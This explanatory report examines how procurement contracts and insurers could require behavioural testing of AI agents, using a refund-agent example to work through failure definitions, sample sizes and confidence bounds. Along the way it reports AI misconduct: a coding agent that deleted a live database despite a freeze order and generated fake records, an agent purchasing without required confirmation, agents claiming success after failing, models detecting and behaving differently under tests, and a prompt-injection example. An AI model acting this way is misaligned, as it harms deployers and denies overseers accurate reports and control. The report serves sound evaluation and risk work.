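# How procurement contracts and insurers could require behavioural testing of AI agents

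## What AI agents do and what counts as evidence of their behaviour

An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of AI program behind ChatGPT and Claude, to plan and take actions through other software with little or no human approval of each step. A chatbot can tell a customer how refunds work, while an agent can look up the order, judge whether the customer qualifies and send the money. Companies and governments buy agents for customer service, office work and programming, and when an agent fails, the buyer, its customers or an insurer bears the loss. Buyers and insurers therefore have a reason to want behavioural evidence, meaning records of what an agent did in tests or in use. A buyer can require this evidence in the purchase contract, and an insurer can make it a condition of cover.

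Definitions of "agent" vary. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) surveyed 30 widely used products and counted a product as an agent only if it had four properties. It had to work with little supervision, pursue a goal through several steps (in practice, at least three uses of a software tool without step-by-step instructions), change things in outside systems rather than merely converse, and handle loosely worded or unfamiliar tasks. For a buyer, the power to change outside systems matters most, because an agent's mistake can then send a wrong payment or delete a file. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026), a proposal for how insurers should handle AI agents, cites a Replit coding agent that deleted a live database after its user had told it to freeze all changes, and then generated about 4,000 fake records.

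An invented example shows how to calculate such losses. A retailer pays $150,000 a year for a customer-service agent that handles 200,000 conversations a year and can grant refunds on its own. A wrongful refund, meaning one that breaks the retailer's policy, costs $400 on average. If the agent's failure rate is 0.1%, so that one conversation in a thousand ends in a wrongful refund, the retailer loses 200 × $400 = $80,000 a year. At 1% it loses $800,000, more than five times the agent's annual fee. Amazon's cloud division announced customer-service agents of this sort on 30 November 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

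### Who is involved, and what each party knows

The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent. It buys the agent from a vendor, which built it by connecting a language model to order records and payment software and adding instructions and safeguards. The vendor usually rents the model from a model provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The retailer pays the vendor and the vendor pays the provider, under separate contracts. The retailer often has no contract with the provider, even though a change to the model can change how the retailer's agent treats customers.

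A tester and an insurer may also be involved. The tester, independent of both vendor and buyer, examines the agent for a fee and reports what it found. The insurer collects a premium and pays for defined losses. It can cover the retailer for money the agent gives away, or the vendor against claims from its own clients.

Each party knows different things about the agent and how it will be used. The provider knows how it trained the model and when it plans to replace it. The vendor has its own test results and has seen the agent fail at other clients. The retailer knows its refund policy and its customers, including the dishonest ones. The insurer initially knows little beyond what the applicant tells it. Staufer and colleagues describe this gap at HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses assemble agents from templates. Neither HubSpot nor the business can fully see what the other contributed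 to the finished agent. A vendor knows far more than the retailer about the agent in general, but it cannot know how often the agent will misapply that retailer's policy until somebody tests the agent with it.

*Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) reports the launch of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which is trying to connect all these parties commercially by offering a standard for agents, audits against it and insurance. Under its plan, a vendor whose agent passes the audit can show buyers the result and may get better insurance terms. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared the audits to car crash tests, which independent bodies carry out rather than carmakers such as Toyota. AIUC is somewhat less independent than this comparison suggests, because it also sells the insurance. It also employs the lead author of *Underwriting the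 Agent Economy*, which is a reason for caution about that proposal's strong support for testing and certification.

### The information problem

Suppose two vendors offer the retailer a refund agent at the same fee. Agent A has a failure rate of 0.1% and agent B a failure rate of 1%, so A saves the retailer $720,000 a year compared with B. The retailer would pay much more for A if it knew this. But if it can't tell the agents apart, and thinks either is equally likely to be the better one, it expects to lose $440,000 a year with whichever it picks and won't pay extra for A. If A costs more to build because of testing and safeguards, its vendor can't earn that money back. The vendor cuts the spending or leaves the market, the average agent gets worse, and buyers become willing to pay even less. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the slang for a faulty used car.

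Insurers face a similar problem. Suppose an insurer offers to cover a year's wrongful refunds for $440,000, the average expected loss, leaving aside its costs and profit. A retailer that knows it has agent A expects to lose $80,000 and declines. A retailer that knows it has agent B accepts, and the insurer collects $440,000 against expected claims of $800,000. This is adverse selection, in which a single price attracts the worst risks. Trout and colleagues consider the danger high for AI agents, since two products that look alike on an application form can differ greatly in their filters and human oversight. But adverse selection requires applicants to know their own risk better than the insurer does. A vendor with extensive test logs does, but a retailer that chose its agent after a good demonstration may know as little as the insurer, in which case the price is wrong and neither side knows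 whether it is too high or too low. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI losses from ordinary business policies.

The public record so far gives little support to the standard reply to the lemons argument. According to that reply, a good vendor that can prove its quality cheaply will publish the proof, and buyers will infer the worst about any vendor that stays silent. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, 25 had no published internal safety results, and for 23 they found no information about third-party testing. They looked only at public material and what developers told them by email, so some vendors may well show results to serious customers in private, which would help a large bank more than a mid-sized retailer.

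*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how much disclosure helps people avoid low-quality AI systems, or "lemons". Each of 330 online participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was fake, and could either decide alone or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. Participants who saw only the systems' names picked lemons about as often as chance would predict. Others saw an accuracy score for each system but not the quality of the data behind it, so a lemon could still have a high score. They picked lemons far less often, and they earned clearly more than the names-only group when three or six of the ten systems were lemons.

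When nine of the ten systems were lemons, the gain in earnings was too small to distinguish from chance, because only one of the four systems with a high score was good. In the pool with three lemons, seven of the eight high-scoring systems were good. A partial measurement is less useful in a bad market because more of the products that pass it are bad in ways it does not cover. The participants were also playing for small sums, and the experimenters guaranteed that the scores were true, a guarantee that a retailer reading a vendor's brochure does not have.

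### Answers, safeguards and measurements

Buyers and insurers have traditionally relied on questionnaires. The retailer might ask, "Does the agent check our refund policy before it pays?", and the vendor ticks yes. The answer takes little effort to get and gives the retailer a written statement it can later hold against the vendor, but it is weak evidence of how the agent behaves. Trout and colleagues point out that insurance applicants often answer wrongly, through misunderstanding or on purpose, and that an annual form misses changes during the year.

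Proof that a safeguard exists is stronger evidence. The vendor might show the retailer the software setting that sends refunds above $500 to a human, or an auditor might confirm that a filter against malicious instructions is running. The buyer then knows that the safeguard is there, but not whether it works. Trout and colleagues compare this to the difference between establishing that a car has brakes and measuring whether it stops within a given distance. For an agent, the equivalent of stopping distance is a measured behaviour, such as the number of wrongful refunds in 1,000 test conversations.

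Inspection is sometimes better evidence than measurement. If the payment software rejects any automatic refund above $500, and an engineer confirms that the agent cannot bypass it, the retailer can be more certain of that limit than any number of test conversations could make it. For the thousands of refunds below the limit, the retailer still needs to measure how often the agent fails. Inspection works best for hard limits in ordinary software, while measurement is needed wherever the outcome depends on how the language model responds to what a customer says.

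### Four kinds of test

**Benchmarks** are standard sets of tasks that produce comparable scores across products. They help buyers draw up a shortlist, but most published results describe the language model alone, without the vendor's instructions, tools and safeguards, and an average score hides the pattern of failures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring consistency separately. Its method is to run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the result over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0.

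Two refund agents can each handle 90% of benchmark tasks correctly but differ in consistency. If one always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, perhaps those involving gift cards, its consistency is 1. If the other fails one time in ten on every task, its consistency is (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. The retailer can fix the first by sending gift-card cases to a human, but this won't work for the second because it could fail on any task. Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy had risen much faster. A higher accuracy score is therefore poor evidence that an agent is more reliable.

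**Performance evaluations** test the complete agent on the work it will do, under the conditions it will meet. For the retailer, a tester would write or collect conversations that resemble the real mix of customers, run them through the agent with the retailer's own policy loaded, and count the wrongful refunds. Three wrongful refunds in 1,000 conversations would suggest a rate of 0.3%, or $240,000 a year, though so few failures leave a wide margin of error. Of the four tests, only this one directly estimates how often the agent will fail in ordinary use, and its accuracy depends on how closely the test conversations resemble real ones. If the tester leaves out angry and confused customers, the estimated failure rate will be too low. Performance evaluations also provide little evidence about rare disasters or about how the agent handles people who set out to cheat.

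In **red teaming**, testers try to make the agent misbehave, as a dishonest customer might. They may invent a sob story over twenty messages, or hide an instruction to approve the refund inside an uploaded receipt. The hidden instruction is a prompt injection, an attack in which text that the agent processes as data takes over its behaviour. Trout and colleagues recommend red teaming to find the upper limit of how bad a failure can be. That seems too strong, because a more inventive fraudster might succeed where the testers failed with the time and access they had. If the testers get the agent to pay out $5,000, the retailer learns only that a loss of that size is possible. Red-team results also do not give a failure rate for ordinary business. If 40 of 100 attacks succeed, it does not follow that 40% of customers will get money they are not owed, because most customers are not attacking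 the agent.

**Fault injection**, which Trout and colleagues call chaos testing, means breaking one part of a system on purpose to see whether the rest keeps working. A tester might make the order database return an error or cut the connection to the payment software halfway through a refund. Rabanser and colleagues score the result as accuracy with the fault divided by accuracy without it, capped at 1, so an agent whose accuracy drops from 90% to 72% scores 0.8.

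If an agent sends a refund, loses the confirmation and tries again, it pays the customer twice. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested this kind of failure by crashing an agent's software after it had received an instruction and then sending the same instruction again. In simple set-ups, the action took effect more than once in 117 of 200 cases. A set-up that gave every action a fixed identity, kept a durable log and checked the outside system after a crash produced no duplicates in 200 cases, but it ran at about one-seventh of the speed of the least protected set-up. When Xu switched off the check after a crash, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 relevant cases the software could not establish whether the action had happened, so a retailer could not tell a customer whether a refund had been sent.

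Xu's trials replayed stored model responses against a small test database of alerts, tickets and case records. They therefore measure the software around the model, not how well a model chooses its actions or how a real payment system would respond. Results are harder to interpret when the model takes part. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of what fault-injection tests can prove about agents, points out that two runs can contain the same fault and end the same way even though the agent had different information. Suppose the tester plants a false record that a parcel never arrived, and the agent wrongly refunds the customer in both runs. In one run, the agent had also retrieved the courier's proof of delivery before it paid, while in the other it retrieved nothing that contradicted the false record. A count of wrongful refunds treats the two runs as equal, but only the first is evidence that the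 agent disregards a correction it already has.

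## Deciding what a test must show and how many trials it needs

Three wrongful refunds in 1,000 test conversations suggest that the retailer will lose $240,000 a year, but a result that small also leaves a loss of about $620,000 plausible. Whether the agent has passed depends on what the retailer decided beforehand. A test specification is the document in which a buyer or insurer records those decisions before the test starts, so that nobody can move the target to fit the results. For the refund agent it might look like this:

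| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Main failure | The agent sends money that the written refund policy, applied to the order record, does not allow |
| Second failure | The agent refuses a refund that the policy requires |
| Conditions | 7,800 different conversations, sampled at random from last year's customer contacts |
| Tools and permissions | The same model version, instructions and payment tools as in use, with automatic refunds capped at $500 |
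| Grading | A program compares payments with the correct outcomes, and a person checks every suspected failure |
| Pass mark | No more than three wrongful refunds |
| Confidence | 95% upper bound on the wrongful-refund rate below 0.1% |

### Defining a failure

A test that counts refunds that break the retailer's policy has to define them precisely, or two people grading the same conversation may disagree. Suppose the policy allows refunds for 30 days, and the agent refunds a customer who asks 33 days after ordering but whose parcel came a week late. One grader counts from the order date and records a wrongful refund, while the other counts from delivery and doesn't. The definition also has to deal with customers who lie. If the policy accepts a photo of damaged goods and the agent pays out on a convincing fake, the retailer has lost money even though the agent followed the policy. A retailer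 that wants to measure the agent's accuracy might leave such cases out, but an insurer that covers them would want them counted.

Two people can check the definition by grading the same pilot conversations separately. The share on which they agree is misleading when failures are rare. Two graders who each flag 5% of conversations can agree on 95% of them even though each confirms only half of the other's flags. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Here the agreement expected by chance is 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, so kappa is (95 − 90.5)/(100 − 90.5) = 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) proposes a minimum of 0.80 on this kind of scale when a score decides whether a system goes into use. Of 55 papers on agent evaluation that Caban surveyed, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic.

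An agent that refuses every refund would score perfectly on a count of wrongful refunds, so the refund specification also counts customers whom the agent wrongly turned away. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found the same loophole in τ-bench, a widely used customer-service benchmark. An agent that sent only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, because those tasks asked for things that the airline's rules forbade and doing nothing counted as correct.

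The failure rate can depend greatly on how broadly failure is defined. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran agents on 507 business tasks and failed any run that left a company record wrong. In one run, the agent correctly told a customer the status of a complaint about a missing parcel, but it failed because it left the complaint marked "open" when the policy required "on hold". By this standard, even the best model failed almost a fifth of its runs on retail tasks. An agent with that failure rate could still almost never send money to the wrong person, so a buyer comparing two vendors' failure rates has to check that both defined failure the same way.

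### Matching the test to real use

A failure rate applies to a particular mix of conversations. Suppose the agent wrongly pays a refund in 0.05% of ordinary conversations and in 2% of those about gift cards. If gift cards make up 1% of conversations, the overall rate is about 0.07%, or 140 wrongful refunds a year. If they make up 5%, the rate is about 0.15%, or 295 refunds. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) points out that more trials do not correct an unrepresentative mix. A random sample of the retailer's own past conversations is therefore more useful than a larger set of scenarios that the vendor wrote for all its clients.

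In large tests, the customer is usually played by another language model. Caban cites an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, the simulated customers made agents look better on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. The simulated customer that Li and colleagues used was also unusually easy to deal with, because it was instructed to stay patient, keep to one goal and state only facts it had been given, while real customers misremember order numbers and change their minds. A retailer can check how much the simulation affects its results by having people play the customer in a few hundred of the same scenarios and comparing the results.

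The tested agent needs the same model version, instructions, tools and spending limits as the one that will serve customers. If the tester switches off the payment tool for safety and asks the agent what it would do, the test measures what the agent says about refunds, not the refunds it makes. Testers usually solve this with a copy of the payment system that uses invented orders and no real money. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for such set-ups includes clearing all data between trials, keeping the correct answers out of the agent's reach, and showing that each task can be solved. The correct answers need checking too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

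### Grading thousands of conversations

Reading the agent's last message is a poor way to grade, because agents often report success after failing. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some company record and ended the conversation normally, so a grader checking only for those two signs would have passed those runs. They instead compared the final database with the correct one. A tester can do the same for refunds by recording in advance what each customer should receive and comparing that with the payments.

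Other questions need judgement, such as whether the agent misled a customer about the policy, and testers often use a second language model as the grader. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, one such grader agreed with human graders on 88.3% of answers, but it wrongly failed 15% of the answers that the humans accepted and wrongly passed 3% of those they rejected. If a grader with the same 15% false-alarm rate assessed 5,000 refund conversations containing five real failures, it would wrongly fail about 750 of the others.

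A tester can correct for these errors, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, by having humans and the model grade the same sample. This gives the share of real failures that the model catches, *d*, and the share of good conversations that it wrongly flags, *f*. If the true failure rate is *p*, the model will report a rate of

*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*),

and the tester can solve for *p*. This works well when failures are common but badly when they are rare. With *d* at 90% and *f* at 1%, a true rate of 0.1% produces a reported rate of 1.09%. If the sample then puts *f* at 1.1% instead of 1%, the corrected failure rate comes out below zero.

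It is safer for a person to check every conversation the grading model flags, about 55 out of 5,000 in this example. That removes the false alarms but not the missed failures. To measure how often the grading model misses failures, the tester can plant known wrongful refunds among the conversations and count how many it catches.

### How many trials are enough

The pass mark follows from the loss the retailer can accept. A failure rate of 0.1% costs it $80,000 a year. If it can absorb at most that much, the test has to show that the true rate is unlikely to be higher than 0.1%.

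Suppose the test finds no failures. If the agent's true failure rate is *p*, each conversation has a chance of 1 − *p* of going well, and *n* independent conversations all go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, a clean run would happen less than one time in 20.

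*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces the method to work by Clopper and Pearson in 1934. A short test can establish little. After 20 trials without a failure, a failure rate of 13.9% is still plausible, and after 50, a rate of 5.8%, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems such as robots. Showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and below 1 in 10,000 about 30,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6, so the 3,000 trials become 4,600. A retailer that can bear a loss of $80,000 has little reason to pay for ten times as many trials to show that the loss is below $8,000.

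*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) applies the bound to a real system that turned plain-language descriptions into engineering models. The system had no failures in 604 cases, which supports a failure rate below about 0.5%. The true limit may be higher, because each case paired a prompt with one of four language models, and cases that share a prompt may succeed or fail together.

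Suppose the refund agent completes 5,000 different test conversations without a wrongful refund. The upper bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%, so up to 120 wrongful refunds a year remain plausible, at a cost of $48,000. If the grader catches only 90% of failures, the bound rises to 0.06%/0.9, or about 0.067%, which is about 133 wrongful refunds a year. These figures also assume that the agent behaves in use as it did in the test, which may not hold for a model that can recognise tests.

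If the same test finds three failures, the best estimate becomes 120 refunds a year, which was previously the worst plausible case. The new upper bound is the failure rate at which three or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. At that rate, the tester would expect about 7.75 failures in 5,000 trials, so the bound is 7.75/5,000 = 0.155%, or about 310 refunds and $124,000 a year. For one, two or five observed failures, the tester would divide 4.7, 6.3 or 10.5 by the number of trials.

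A test that allows no failures can easily reject a good agent. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.02%, a fifth of what the retailer allows, has only a 55% chance of completing 3,000 conversations without a failure. If the tester runs 7,800 conversations and allows up to three failures, the retailer gets the same assurance that the rate is below 0.1%, and the good agent passes 93% of the time. The longer test requires 4,800 more conversations, so the choice of pass mark affects how much the test costs whoever pays for it.

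A vendor that can keep retaking the test may eventually pass by chance. An agent exactly at the 0.1% limit passes one time in 20, so it will probably pass at least once in 14 attempts. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum results before the runs begin. The specification should also require the tester to report every attempt, including any the vendor abandoned.

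### Why repeating a scenario adds little

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Writing 5,000 scenarios takes a lot of work, so a tester may write 250 and run each one 20 times. But runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way. An agent that can apply the policy on late parcels will probably handle the late-parcel scenario correctly all 20 times, and the tester will learn little from the last 19 runs about how it handles gift cards or anything else.

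Statisticians describe this with a within-scenario correlation, which is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if all runs of a scenario end the same way. For *m* runs per scenario and a correlation of *r*, the tester divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 20 runs and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so 5,000 trials are equivalent to about 750 independent ones. The table shows what a test without failures would establish after this adjustment.

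| How the tester spends 5,000 trials | Worth in independent trials | Upper bound on wrongful refunds a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 scenarios, run once | 5,000 | about 120 |
| 1,000 scenarios, run 5 times | about 2,270 | about 260 |
| 250 scenarios, run 20 times | about 750 | about 800 |

With 250 scenarios, the plausible loss rises from $48,000 to about $320,000 a year, although the vendor can truthfully advertise "5,000 tests, no failures" in both cases. Repeating each scenario more times hardly helps. Running each of the 250 scenarios 100 times would cost five times as much and provide only as much evidence as about 815 independent trials.

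The correlation is uncertain, because a test with no failures can't show how failures cluster. The tester has to take a value from earlier tests that had failures, so the divisor is only approximate. A cautious insurer can instead count each scenario once, in which case 250 clean scenarios support a bound of 1.2%, or about 2,400 wrongful refunds a year.

Counting every run as new evidence is an easy mistake to make. In a simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu found that it understated the standard error, the usual measure of a result's uncertainty, by a factor of 2.9. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar gap in a real reading test that asked several questions about each passage. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) corrects the standard error, so a buyer can reasonably insist that the test report include the corrected figure and the number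 of distinct scenarios.

### Average success and consistency

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability *s*, it succeeds *k* times out of *k* with probability *s*ᵏ, which researchers call pass^*k*. An agent that fails at random one time in ten has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting a given task right five times out of five. A single run per task can't distinguish this agent from one that always fails on the same tenth of the tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticises published results for relying too often on single runs.

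Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times on each of 18 models. These are four of the results, published in August 2026:

| Model | Average success | Tasks right in all 20 runs | Tasks never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 had nearly the same average score, but Claude Opus 5 got almost twice as many tasks right every time. GPT-6 Astra averaged seven points less than GPT-5.4 but was far more consistent in both its successes and its failures. A company could give its staff the 147 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never got right. That would be harder with Kimi K3, which sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on about four-fifths of the tasks. Agents are also inconsistent outside customer service. On one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench*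 (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents did not get any task right in all three attempts.

If each customer asks only once, the retailer's yearly loss depends on the agent's average performance, not its consistency. But if the agent correctly refuses an invalid claim 90% of the time, a customer who tries up to ten times has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65% chance of getting the money. The retailer could require the agent to refuse clear-cut invalid claims in 20 out of 20 runs, or have the payment software block further requests on an order once the agent has refused one.

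A tester who plans to run a scenario 20 times will learn more by changing the customer's wording each time than by repeating it exactly. Rabanser and colleagues found that models often gave different results when someone reworded the same request, and that some models were much more sensitive to this than others.

### Attacks and rare disasters

A dishonest customer who retries a claim is a simple kind of attacker, and red-team results depend heavily on how long the attacker keeps going. If each independent attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 64%. Trout and colleagues also warn that a model's refusals often weaken over a long conversation, so a test limited to single messages will make the agent look safer than it is. A red-team result means little unless the report states how many attempts the testers made, how much time they had, and what they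 knew about the agent's instructions.

To estimate a yearly loss from such a result, the retailer would also have to know how many people will attack the agent and how hard they will try. If 100 fraudsters a year make ten attempts each, and each attempt has a 2% chance of working, about 18 of the fraudsters will succeed at least once. But if one of them posts a working trick online, thousands of people may use it and succeed far more often than 2% of the time. No test of the agent can predict that, so the red-team part of the specification should set a budget of hours and attempts and ask for a list of successful attacks, the effort each one took and the most money it obtained. After the vendor has fixed the weaknesses, the testers should attack again with methods the vendor has not seen.

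Rare disasters are a problem even without attackers. Suppose one conversation in a million triggers a fault that makes the agent send $500 refunds on 10,000 orders. The retailer can expect to lose $5 million this way once every five years. That averages $1 million a year, more than 12 times the $80,000 it was prepared to lose on ordinary mistakes. But showing that the rate is below one in a million would take three million clean trials, or 15 years of the retailer's conversations. An average score also hides such a fault, so Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score and treat them as separate limits.

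The retailer can restrict what the agent is able to do, because an instruction is not enough. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without getting the user confirmation it was supposed to obtain. Trout and colleagues describe the "rule of two", a guideline under which an agent may have at most two of three powers: handling input from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with the outside world or making important changes inside the company. The refund agent has all three, because it reads whatever customers send, looks up their orders and pays out money. To comply fully, the retailer would have to give a person the final say on every refund, which would remove much of the reason for buying the agent.

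A spending limit is a cheaper compromise. If the payment software stops all automatic refunds once they reach $50,000 in a day, and staff find the fault before the next morning, the $5 million loss falls to at most $50,000, or an average of $10,000 a year. An engineer can verify the limit in an afternoon by trying to exceed it.

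## Why a passed test can mislead

A failure rate from a test is less dependable than a spending limit in the payment software, which holds whatever the agent does. If the refund agent completes 5,000 test conversations without a wrongful refund, the retailer can expect to lose no more than about $48,000 a year, but only if the agent treats real customers as it treated the simulated ones. It may treat them differently if the test covered the wrong work, the model detected that it was being tested, the vendor prepared the agent for the test, or someone has changed the agent since.

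### A test of the wrong work

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into one index of how capable each model is. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports how these two and four other models did on tasks from Epoch's own work, graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, and no model met the standard on any task. A buyer relying only on the index would have had no reason to prefer either leading model.

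Epoch had run an earlier round in October. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that each of six models attempted 11 tasks once, without human help but with about as much background as a new employee would get. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a mistake that GPT-6 Astra made while running a pilot experiment on other models. It set too low a limit on how much text those models could use, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. A grader who checked only that the report was complete might have passed the report.

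In a study of this size, luck may account for part of the 17-point gap. Testing models on different tasks can also reverse their ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee found a similar split within Epoch's index for an earlier pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 but trailed it on software engineering by 164 to 167.

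None of these tests involves refunds, so they are little help in predicting which model will better apply the retailer's refund policy. To choose between two shortlisted agents, the retailer can run both on a few hundred of its own past conversations. If it has already bought an agent based on someone else's test, it can look for types of conversation that are common in its records but missing from the test, such as those where a customer returns half of a discounted bundle.

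### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. A model that detects a test may follow the rules more strictly than it would with real customers. It may also behave worse in a simulation than in real use, because it infers that its simulated actions have no consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a record came from a test. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of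 the three commercial families, with scores rising from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic, 0.76 to 0.87 for Google and 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI.

These scores probably overstate how often an agent notices a test while it is working, because the experimenters asked the models directly. The test records also contained many short questions and answers, while the real ones were more often coding sessions, and a model could use that difference to tell them apart. A refund test built from real customer messages might be harder to spot. But if an agent doesn't mention a test, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't noticed one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used the internal activity of six openly available models to distinguish test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale for every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's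 answers contained no sign that the model had noticed a test.

Model providers report the same problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 (quoted in Willison, 2025). The tests used extreme scenarios, such as an opportunity for blackmail, and the model often remarked that they looked like tests, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview, released in 2026, Anthropic also looked inside the model and found signs that it was treating the situation as a possible test in about 29% of the transcripts from the main behavioural tests, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the system card.

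It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. But Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers altered a model's internal representation of being tested and its safety-related behaviour changed. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested too often for the results to be reliable.

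A certificate therefore describes how the agent behaved in conditions it may have recognised as a test, and it may behave differently in real use. This concern is greatest for staged scenarios of serious misconduct, which models seem to identify most readily. It is smaller for routine refund requests, where the agent has less reason to behave differently.

A cautious insurer can estimate how much the doubt matters by discarding the trials that the agent may have recognised, though the tester will rarely know the true share. Suppose the agent recognised half of the 5,000 test conversations and behaved better than usual in those. Only the other 2,500 are evidence of its normal behaviour, so the upper bound doubles to 0.12%, or $96,000 a year. If it recognised 90% of them, only 500 trials remain, and the bound rises to 0.6%, or $480,000 a year.

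Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness alongside safety results, and a buyer can ask its tester for one. The buyer can also supply real conversations for the test. One method removes the last part of a real conversation and has the model under test write a new ending. When Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues tried this, the model that wrote the original conversation still affected how test-like the conversation seemed, even after they replaced the last nine messages. They advise using conversations produced by a model from the same family as the one under test. A retailer switching to an agent from another provider won't have any, so it could first collect some in a pilot where the new agent serves real customers and staff approve every payment.

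### Preparing for the test

A vendor that knows the test questions can improve its score without improving the agent. It might run a public benchmark, find 40 failures and write an instruction to fix each one. The agent then passes, but its failure rate in other conversations may be unchanged. A score can also rise by accident if the test questions were on the internet when the provider collected text to train the model. Hong and colleagues compare training a model for a benchmark to preparing a student for the SAT, a US college entrance exam.

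Testers can check for this by using new questions. Mantell and Stewart describe how Epoch had models play *Slay the Spire*, a strategy game from nearly a decade ago that was covered extensively in their training data, and its sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its games at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. It was clearly not relying only on material about the old game, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the comparison can't show how much that material helped. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model, describes a similar precaution, a test made from the previous three months' material because the model might have seen older items in training.

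For a fair comparison, the tester needs old and new scenarios of equal difficulty. Suppose the refund agent fails one of 1,000 public scenarios and nine of 1,000 new ones written by the same method. If the two sets were equally hard for the agent, each of the ten failures would be equally likely to fall in either set, and the chance of at least nine falling in the new set would be 11/1,024, or about 1%. Given that result, the retailer should ignore the public score and use the new one.

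Keeping the questions secret helps, but they don't stay secret for long. The agent usually runs on the vendor's computers, so the vendor receives every test conversation as it happens. The tester therefore has to treat used questions as public and replace them. It should also show the buyer a sample, so that the buyer can judge whether the questions resemble its business.

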